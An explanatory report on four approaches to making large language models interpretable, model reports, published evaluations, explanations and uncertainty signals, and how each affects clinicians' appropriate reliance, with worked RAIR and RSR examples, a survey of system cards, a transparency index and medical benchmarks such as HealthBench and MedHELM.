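# Model reports, published evaluations, explanations and uncertainty: four ways to make language models interpretable, and what they do for trust in medicine

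## What are the four approaches, and what would count as better trust?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Once its developer has trained it on an enormous body of writing, it can answer questions, summarise records and draft letters without separate programming for each task. People now use these models for decisions about health as well as for office work. The models also produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These usually read as smoothly as true ones, so their style gives a doctor little warning.

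Interpretability, in the broad sense, is the extent to which people can understand a model correctly, by any means. It is useful in medicine because a clinician who knows when a model's advice is reliable can use the good advice and refuse the bad.

Different people need different information about a model. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) lists model developers, business decision-makers, people who build applications on a model, end users, regulators and auditors, and people affected by a model's output even if they never use it. In a hospital, the company that makes the model has to find its faults and decide whether it is ready for release. The hospital that adapts the model has to judge whether it suits the work of a particular ward. A clinician has to decide whether to act on a single answer while a patient waits. The patient may later want to contest that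 decision, and a regulator has to check what the company and the hospital claim. A long technical document could serve the hospital's purchasing committee well but be useless to a clinician who has to decide quickly.

Liao and Vaughan, then both at Microsoft Research, conclude from this that, in general, information about a model is good if it helps a particular person reach a particular goal. How much people need depends on the stakes, and someone who generates a poem for fun may need almost none.

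### The four approaches

Liao and Vaughan sort the existing methods into four groups: model reporting, publishing evaluation results, providing explanations and communicating uncertainty. An imaginary hospital can illustrate all four. It has installed a language-model tool that answers doctors' questions about blood thinner doses.

A model report is a document that describes how a developer made a model, what it is meant for, how well it performs and where its limits lie. One popular format is the model card, which Google and the model-sharing company Hugging Face have adopted. In the imaginary hospital, the pharmacists read in the report that the developer does not intend the model for children's doses, so they keep the tool off the children's ward.

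Evaluation results are the outcomes of tests. They often appear in model reports, but outside auditors and researchers publish them too. Liao and Vaughan give them their own heading because it is so hard to decide what to test a language model for. Suppose the dosing tool answers 92% of test questions correctly overall, but only 70% of the questions about patients with kidney disease. A kidney specialist needs the 70% figure far more than the overall one. It comes from a disaggregated evaluation, which breaks results down by patient group, condition or task.

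Explanations are meant to show why a model produced a particular output, or how it works in general. A tool that recommends halving a dose might also display the blood test that indicates poor kidney function and a passage from a clinical guideline. A doctor can check both but can't determine from them whether they influenced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful only when it matches what produced the output.

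Communicating uncertainty means showing how likely an output is to be right. The tool might mark a dose "low confidence" when a patient takes an unusual combination of drugs, so the doctor calls the pharmacist. This signal is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

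Liao and Vaughan also distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a model can and cannot do, from mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how it arrives at its outputs. Model reports and evaluation results mainly support functional understanding, while explanations aim at mechanistic understanding. Confidence signals are harder to classify. They are closer to functional understanding because they concern whether an answer is likely to be right, not how the model reached it, but they apply to individual answers rather than to the model as a whole.

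Mechanistic understanding is not better than functional understanding in every setting. Medicine has often relied on functional understanding alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Exposing a mechanism can even do harm. Liao and Vaughan describe earlier work with collaborators in which people who saw the internals of a simple linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, became worse at catching its mistakes. The evidence pointed to information overload as the cause.

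Liao and Vaughan use "transparency" to mean informational transparency, which is what a developer should disclose about a model, or a system built on it, so that other people can understand it appropriately. In the technical literature, "interpretability" often has a narrower meaning, the study of a model's internals, such as its numerical weights and the activity of its artificial neurons. A model card contributes nothing to interpretability in that sense. From here on, this report uses the word more broadly, to include informational transparency, so a model card may contribute a great deal.

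All four approaches began with smaller models, most of which had a single job. Each is harder to apply to language models. Nobody can list everything such a model can do before people try it, and the same question may get a different answer the second time. Companies also keep much of their training data and methods secret. Liao and Vaughan warn that disclosure can shift the burden of safety from the company to the user, who may lack the training to understand what is disclosed, and that information without control frustrates people. A doctor who learns that the dosing tool is weak on kidney disease gains little if the hospital's software doesn't let her change the dose.

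### Base model, adapted model, application

A report, test result or explanation describes a particular model or system, and it is easy to mistake which one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build these systems in stages. Pre-training on massive amounts of data produces a base model. Further training adapts it, for instance to medical questions or to the preferences of human raters. Developers then combine one or more models with other components to make a system that people can use. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

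The imaginary dosing tool has a similar history. One company trained the base model and adapted it to follow instructions. A software firm then added retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a library and gives the model documents to draw on and cite. The hospital wrote its own standing instructions and added a filter that blocks certain questions. Each step can change the answers that doctors see. If the 92% came from a test of the base model, it doesn't describe the tool that the hospital's doctors use. An outdated guideline in the search results can lead even an excellent model to give bad advice, while a mediocre model may do well if the search finds the right page.

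Different people also need evidence about different stages. Liao and Vaughan give the example of a search engine, whose developers may want to know how the base model performed because they are deciding what to build, while an auditor judging the deployed product may find that test irrelevant. Providers also keep updating their models after release, often without publishing the details, and every update reaches the applications that depend on the model, so a hospital's own test in March may not describe its tool in June. When something goes wrong, the fault is hard to trace because, according to Bengio and colleagues, model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

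### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Technology companies have often presented transparency as a way to build trust. Liao and Vaughan side with researchers who instead want it to help people trust a system only as much as it deserves. A model report that makes doctors more wary by disclosing serious weaknesses may therefore be a success.

To test whether information has this effect, researchers have to separate what people feel from what they do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows older research on automation in defining trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help with a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings, such as agreement with "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is the behaviour of following the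 advice or not, which an observer can record directly.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A junior doctor at the end of a night shift may follow a tool she distrusts because she has no time to look things up, while a consultant who trusts the same tool may overrule it for a patient he has known for years.

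In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings on a scale of trust and belief correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the explanations gave the system higher ratings, while people who used the underlying evidence gave it lower ones. A questionnaire alone would be a poor guide to what clinicians will do when the AI recommends a wrong dose.

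Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace both ideas to work from the 1990s on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. They give automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as one of the mental mechanisms behind over-reliance. A doctor with this tendency may still reject a particular piece of wrong advice, and so avoid over-reliance in that case. Causes of under-reliance include overconfidence and a loss of faith after seeing a machine make mistakes.

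Better trust leads people to accept more of the AI's correct advice, or less of its wrong advice, without an equal increase in the other kind of error. Higher trust ratings or more frequent agreement with the AI are not enough.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring appropriate reliance by counting how often people end up with the right answer when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If a doctor and the AI both give the right answer, she may have relied on its advice or already known the answer, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

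Their remedy is to ask for two answers. The person first decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. With right and wrong answers at each of three points (first answer, advice, final answer) there are eight possible sequences. In four of them the person's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, since nobody can tell from agreement who relied on whom. The other four yield two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

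$$
\text{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CA}_i}
\qquad\qquad
\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CSR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{IA}_i}
$$

Here $i$ runs over the $N$ cases in an experiment, and every term is 1 or 0. $\text{CA}_i$ (correct advice) is 1 when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. $\text{CAIR}_i$ (correct AI reliance) is 1 when the person's final answer in such a case is right. $\text{IA}_i$ (incorrect advice) is 1 when the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ (correct self-reliance) is 1 when the person then kept the right answer. RAIR is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrected when the AI was right. RSR is the share of right first answers that a person kept when the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

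An invented example shows why it is useful to have both ratios. A doctor answers a series of yes-or-no diagnostic questions and disagrees with the AI on 60 of them. The AI is right on 40 of these and the doctor on the other 20. The doctor works through the cases twice, first with only the AI's advice and then, with no memory of the first round, with an explanation as well.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Advice only | With explanation |
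|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 8 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 | 18 |

With advice only, the doctor corrects 30 of 40 mistakes, so RAIR is 75%, and keeps 8 of 20 right answers, so RSR is 40%. The other 12 right answers become wrong, leaving a net gain of 18 correct answers. With the explanation, the doctor corrects 36 of the 40 mistakes, so RAIR rises to 90%, but keeps only 2 of the 20 right answers, so RSR falls to 10%. The other 18 right answers become wrong, so the net gain is still 18.

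The explanation changed the doctor's behaviour a good deal but left her accuracy the same, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the change. With advice only, she followed the AI in 75% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, which shows a limited ability to tell one from the other. With the explanation, she followed it in 90% of both, so she had lost that ability and could have done equally well by following the AI in a random 90% of cases. If a researcher had asked her to rate her trust in the AI, her rating might well have gone up.

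The difference matters to patients even though the total is unchanged. Doctors gave up a right answer in 18 cases instead of 12. Schemmer and colleagues say it matters a great deal ethically whether a person would have failed anyway or was misled by the advice. The arithmetic also weights every mistake equally, which no clinician would do.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter standard, counting reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Of the 60 disputed answers, the doctor alone gets 20 right and the AI alone gets 40. Together they get 38, with or without the explanation, so the doctor would have done slightly better to follow the AI's answer every time. A useful explanation would raise RAIR without lowering RSR. If it brought RAIR to 90% and RSR to 70%, the doctor would correct 36 mistakes and lose only 6 right answers, and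 50 of the 60 final answers would be right.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

The example may look contrived, but Schoeffer and colleagues show that the problem is general. Let $p$ be the share of an AI's recommendations that are right, and suppose a person follows a share $A$ of them with no ability to tell right from wrong. For yes-or-no decisions the expected accuracy is

$$
A\,p + (1-A)(1-p).
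$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this rises as $A$ rises. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who blindly follows half of its advice will be right 50% of the time, and one who blindly follows 90% will be right 66% of the time. An intervention that only makes people more compliant will therefore appear to succeed if the AI is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues also describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow the AI less often (30% of the time, down from 50%), but only when it is right. With the other, they follow it 90% of the time and are wrong whenever they reject its advice.

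Several of these patterns have appeared in experiments outside medicine. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. For some participants, the program highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. This group's RAIR was 39%, against 30% for those who saw only the advice, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR (69% against 72%) and trust ratings (4.40 against 4.45 out of 7) barely differed. The highlighted words seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them more credulous, and trust ratings alone would not have revealed this. But participants did not do significantly better with the AI than alone, so they did not meet the stricter standard.

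*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the case of the invented doctor. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to influential features, and a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The direction of this trade-off is more certain than its size, because the ranges of uncertainty were wide and the drop in RSR could have been anywhere between 1% and 25%.

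A rise in a single summary score can be just as hard to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that people got better at telling the two apart. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

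RAIR and RSR also have limits. They require a first answer made without help, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions the advice is already on the screen when the person starts to think. People may also stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. The ratios leave out cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which may be the most dangerous kind of agreement in a hospital because it can stop further checking. They also work only if advice is either right or wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct. If a discharge summary had nine correct statements and one wrong dose, a researcher would have to break it into separate decisions before scoring it.

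Researchers have not agreed on these or any other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 a measure of over-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or paid online workers, and many set tasks unrelated to anything the participants knew about. The review also cites evidence that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as a task gets harder. Experiments in which online workers judge hotel reviews are therefore weak evidence of how a cardiologist will respond to a wrong AI diagnosis.

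## What does a model report tell its readers?

Most model reports derive from a format that Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released machine-learning model to come with a short document with nine headings. One of their examples was a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Heading | The reader's question | Entry for the smile detector |
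|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it, when, and what kind of model is it? | Google researchers; a neural network for images |
| Intended use | What is it for, and what is it not for? | Finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | For which people or conditions might results differ? | Age and gender |
| Metrics | How did the developer measure performance? | Rates of missed smiles and false detections |
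| Evaluation data | What did the developer test it on? | A public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | What did it learn from? | Other photographs from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | How well does it work, overall and for each group? | Error rates by age and gender, separately and combined |
| Ethical considerations | Whom could it harm or expose? | The people pictured are public figures |
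| Caveats and recommendations | What is still unknown? | No results by race or skin type |

The "factors" and "quantitative analyses" sections together require a disaggregated evaluation, which Liao and Vaughan say can also expose unfairness. A dermatologist considering a program that classifies moles would look in these sections for results on dark skin. If she found none, she would hope for an admission of this gap under "caveats", like the one in the smile detector's card.

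### From datasheets to system cards

A model card has room for only a few lines on training data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a fuller document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. The people who assemble a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they obtained and cleaned it, what others should use it for and who will maintain it. A children's hospital could learn from a good datasheet that a collection of intensive-care records has almost no patients under 16, and so be wary of any model trained on it.

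The companies that build the most capable language models now publish system cards, which cover a model together with safeguards such as filters. These are much longer than Mitchell's form and emphasize different topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), hallucinations, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Its chapter on health is about three pages long.

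Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version on general release. Anthropic reports tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, speed up AI research or break into computers. Other chapters cover its responses to harmful requests, its behaviour as an agent, and its abilities in areas such as coding, law and office work. The chapter on alignment takes up about 49 pages, the one on the model's own welfare takes up 27, and healthcare takes up two.

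Those two pages give results on two benchmarks, or standard tests. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations with patients, marked against criteria written by experts, and Fable 5.1 scored 66.7%. On HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 conversations written by physicians and covers clinical consultations, documentation and research, it scored 74.2%. After a deduction for long-winded answers, the scores fall to 60% and 62.1%. Anthropic also discloses that another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, did the marking, and that Claude Opus 5 replaced Fable 5.1 whenever a safety filter blocked it. The scores therefore reflect a combination of models.

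This gives a hospital little basis for deciding whether to buy a tool that summarises patients' notes. Documentation is one of the three kinds of task in HealthBench Professional, but Anthropic gives no separate score for it. The healthcare pages also don't give results by medical specialty or patient group. In the language tests, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on general-knowledge questions across 42 languages. Anthropic remarks elsewhere that quality varies by language, so someone who works in a multilingual city can't tell from the average how well the model does in a particular language, such as Yoruba.

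Some of the most useful information for a hospital is outside the healthcare pages. When answering factual questions from memory, the model declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A hospital might reasonably prefer Mythos 5 because it is more cautious. Anthropic also found the new model less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs it had not received, which matters for a tool that summarises records. The report also has four pages of tests on conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

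The card has one paragraph on training data. Anthropic used "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a cutoff date of June 2026. A doctor can at least tell from that date that the model will not have learned about a guideline issued in July. But the section on training does not give the amount of data, the share of it that is medical, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical settings) or the computing power used. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists similar gaps for the previous version, Fable 5. OpenAI described the data behind GPT-5.6 in equally general terms, as a mixture of public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

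The card also contains little about intended use as Mitchell defines it. Anthropic refers readers to a separate usage policy for prohibited uses and the conditions on high-risk uses.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers contributed too, but the company may see their findings before they appear in the card. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what advanced models can do, assessed how far the next version, Mythos 5.2, could carry out AI research. METR disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Such an assessment is better than none, but it is weaker evidence than a report over which the developer has no say.

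### Why language models fit the form badly

The smile detector takes a photograph and returns a yes or a no, so its developers could fill in all nine headings. Liao and Vaughan observe that it is hard even to describe a language model's possible inputs and outputs. Companies tend to list broad uses such as "summarization" or to show a few sample questions and answers. The samples can mislead, since a company can pick the ones that came out well, and Liao and Vaughan ask who should choose them. A hospital that sees ten flawless discharge summaries in a sales brochure learns little about how good the rest will be.

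The "Factors" section is almost impossible to complete for a general-purpose model, because the patient groups that matter depend on the task. Kidney function matters for a tool that recommends doses, length of stay for one that summarises notes, and first language for one that writes to patients. The developer can't anticipate all of these factors, let alone test them.

Training data is hard to report on because of its scale as well as its secrecy. Developers train these models on hundreds of billions of words or word fragments, many of them scraped from the web without a particular topic in mind. Liao and Vaughan think nobody could convey the full make-up of such a collection, though a developer could still describe its most important characteristics. They also want reports to cover the later training that steers a model's behaviour, including what it will refuse to do. Companies have made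 some progress on this. Anthropic has published the "constitution", a statement of the values it trains Claude to follow, and the card for Fable 5.1 refers to it.

When Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023, companies often updated models without announcing it, but they now document at least some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a separate report on one month's update to two models, with new sections on health and mental health. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has a further addendum for Luna, dated 29 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log. Companies also correct the documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 in June and two days later fixed several charts that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable".

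Part of the difficulty for a hospital is now keeping up with new releases. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. On 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, it released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A purchasing committee that meets every three months could read a card carefully and find at its next meeting that the company had since released a newer model.

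Even an excellent, up-to-date model card covers only the developer's work. Unless the software firm and the hospital that adapt the model also write reports, doctors have a report on the original model but none on the product they are using.

### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure disclosure. Foundation models are large models that other products build on, including language models and some image generators. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a written standard for adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their main models,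 according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

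Companies were least open about topics such as training data, computing power, how people use the models and the consequences of that use. They disclosed more about test results, but often left out details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may get a score that overstates its ability.

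The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of a year's progress seems to have disappeared. Part of the drop may come from changes in method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies new to the Index. They also scored companies that had not submitted a report, whereas every company in the 2024 edition had submitted one. But the new companies can't explain the whole drop, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

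IBM's score weakens the argument that commercial secrecy makes disclosure impossible, and so does the difference between types of company. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build their models. Business customers may be better placed than consumers to demand answers, which is encouraging for hospitals.

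However, the Index measures how much a company discloses, and a company could score well by being frank about a poor model, so a high score is not a medical recommendation. The Index also goes out of date quickly. The 2025 edition covered Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

Hospitals are particularly interested in what happens after release, including whether others have had trouble with the same model. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a separate study of 13 providers by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The organisation's researchers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well companies share information about usage and report incidents, among other practices.

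### Short labels for clinicians

A doctor on a ward round will not read 200 pages. In *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020), Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page label instead and filled one in for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label below uses their headings, but the tool and all the figures are invented. The tool drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital.

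| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Discharge Drafter 2.3; adult medical wards of one hospital; label dated 3 November |
| Summary | Drafts a discharge summary from the notes of one hospital stay. A doctor must check and sign every draft. |
| Mechanism | A general-purpose language model from an outside company processes typed notes, drug charts and blood results. It has no access to scanned letters. |
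| Validation and performance | Two doctors checked 300 drafts. Eighteen (6%) left out something important, and six (2%) had a wrong drug or dose. For stays of over two weeks, 9 of 50 drafts (18%) left out something important. |
| Uses and directions | For adults going home from medical wards. Compare the drug list with the drug chart before signing. |
| Warnings | Do not use for children, maternity patients or patients transferred from other hospitals. Do not use a draft to decide on treatment. If the supplier changes the language model, stop until the hospital has repeated its checks. |
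| Other information | Contact in the pharmacy; full test results; date of next review |

A doctor sending a patient home after three weeks can learn from this label that nearly one in five drafts for long stays leaves out something important. For shorter stays the figure is 9 in 250, or under 4%. No developer's system card could contain these numbers, because they depend on how this hospital keeps its notes. Two doctors had to check 300 drafts against the original records to produce them, and they would have to repeat much of that work if the model changed.

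The Coalition for Health AI, an American group that includes health systems and technology companies, released a draft model card in 2024. It resembles a nutrition label and is more detailed than Sendak's page. The developer of a health product fills in the intended users and patients, known risks and biases, maintenance plans, funding sources, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety. The card also has a field for any foundation model inside the product. This helps with the undocumented middle of the chain, because a hospital that knows which model its supplier uses can at least look up the right system card.

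### Writing and reading the reports

Developers can have a good template for a model report and still fill it in poorly. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and a clinician would need the last two most.

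Some of this may be reluctance to advertise faults, but writers also have trouble with the task itself. Liao and Vaughan describe earlier research with collaborators on people who had to document a dataset they had worked with. These people struggled to see how the requested information related to responsible AI. They didn't know who would read the document or how much detail to include, and some weren't sure what counted as a dataset. Writers who don't know who their readers are will be unlikely to write anything useful under a heading such as "ethical considerations".

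Model reports can be hard to read. Liao and Vaughan cite research in which designers and analysts without training in machine learning found standard documentation too technical and its long text cumbersome. Even readers who follow these reports closely may skip parts of them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a post by a blogger who routinely reviews major system cards, calls this one "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and then says it will gloss over whatever has not changed much.

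Kasia Chmielinski and colleagues, including Mitchell and Vaughan, drew on this kind of experience in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024). CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Documents should be similar enough in format for readers to compare products, be understandable to their intended audience, help that audience do something, and stay accurate over time. The framework allows trade-offs between these aims, and medicine needs that flexibility. The discharge label is legible and actionable, but because each hospital tests on its own notes, its 6% can't be compared directly with another hospital's figure. Two companies' HealthBench scores are easier to compare, provided the companies marked the answers in the same way, but are less useful to a doctor with a draft to sign.

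In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and colleagues studied model cards that let readers explore the documentation and try the model on their own examples. Thirty people, including machine-learning experts and analysts without that training, commented on ordinary and interactive cards while using them. The researchers concluded that interactivity could help non-experts explore a model and question its results, if the design gave them enough guidance. Because the study relied on people's comments, it can't establish that interactive cards improve their decisions.

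For the discharge tool, an interactive report might let a doctor pick "stays over two weeks" and see the nine drafts with important omissions next to the original notes. Comparing them would probably teach her more about what to check than the 18% figure would. Letting her try a few cases herself is risky, because a tool that leaves out something important in 6% of drafts will produce five drafts in a row without such an omission about 73% of the time.

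## What do published evaluation results show?

Most performance figures in a model card are benchmark scores. To produce one, researchers collect questions, decide what counts as a good answer, run the model, grade its answers and average the grades. Their choices at each step can change the score substantially.

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, so a computer can grade it by checking whether the model picked the right option. The best models now get about 99% of the questions right, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from each other. Questions about real patients don't come with answer options, so newer benchmarks use free-text answers, which are much harder to grade.

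### HealthBench and MedHELM

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message that the model has to answer. Each conversation has a rubric that lists what the answer should and should not contain, and adds up to 10 points for each good feature and subtracts up to 10 for each bad one. Another language model checks the answer against the rubric, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible.

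| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about stomach ulcers | +3 | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient that a few days of ibuprofen would be fine | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15/18 = 83% | 10/18 = 56% |

Answer B contradicts itself and could lead to a serious bleed, but it still earns 56% because the good advice offsets the bad in the score. A model that averages 56% may give mediocre answers throughout or a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones.

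Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) object in *MedHELM* that HealthBench rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers and that the model cannot ask a follow-up question. They think HealthBench is a good test for a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but a poor one for an assistant that works alongside a clinician.

HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, uses clinicians' own questions and is harder. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that physicians were trying to make models fail in about a third of its examples. The researchers also had specialists answer every question, with unlimited time and web access. The specialists scored 43.7, against 48.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59 for its ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. By September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 74.2, or 62.1 after the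 deduction for long answers.

Specialists writing to a colleague leave out what both of them know and may lose points for each omission, so their scores don't show that they are wrong more than half the time. The deduction for length, 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, partly corrects for this. If Anthropic used the same formula, Fable 5.1 lost 12 points because its answers averaged about 6,100 characters, or roughly a thousand words, which is a lot for a doctor to read between patients.

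The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. According to LLM Reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored only about 32 to 33 in June 2026 on a subset of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations.

For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to sort 121 tasks that hospital staff do into 22 subcategories and five broad categories, then found or built at least one benchmark for each subcategory. The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks and compares nine models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.76 to 0.89 for communicating with patients, 0.63 to 0.77 for supporting clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. They did best at extracting information from notes and struggled to calculate medical values from them, which is a concern for hospitals that want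 a dosing tool.

The MedHELM leaderboard ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all the benchmarks. In the published comparison, win rates ran from 23% to 66%, while average scores ran only from 0.68 to 0.77. A model that loses narrowly on most benchmarks gets a very low win rate, so the ranking makes small differences look large. Win rates also depend on which models are included. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led the leaderboard in February 2026 with 70.3%, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 66% because the set of models had changed. *Medmarks* (2026), a newer open suite, covers more models, testing 61 on 30 benchmarks.

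### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly. Its score is 90%, but another 500 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

$$
\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}
= 0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{500}}
\approx 0.90 \pm 0.026,
$$

where $\hat p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. The interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. Smaller tests are much less precise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100. Its interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not mean that the rival is better. (If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison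 could detect a smaller difference.)

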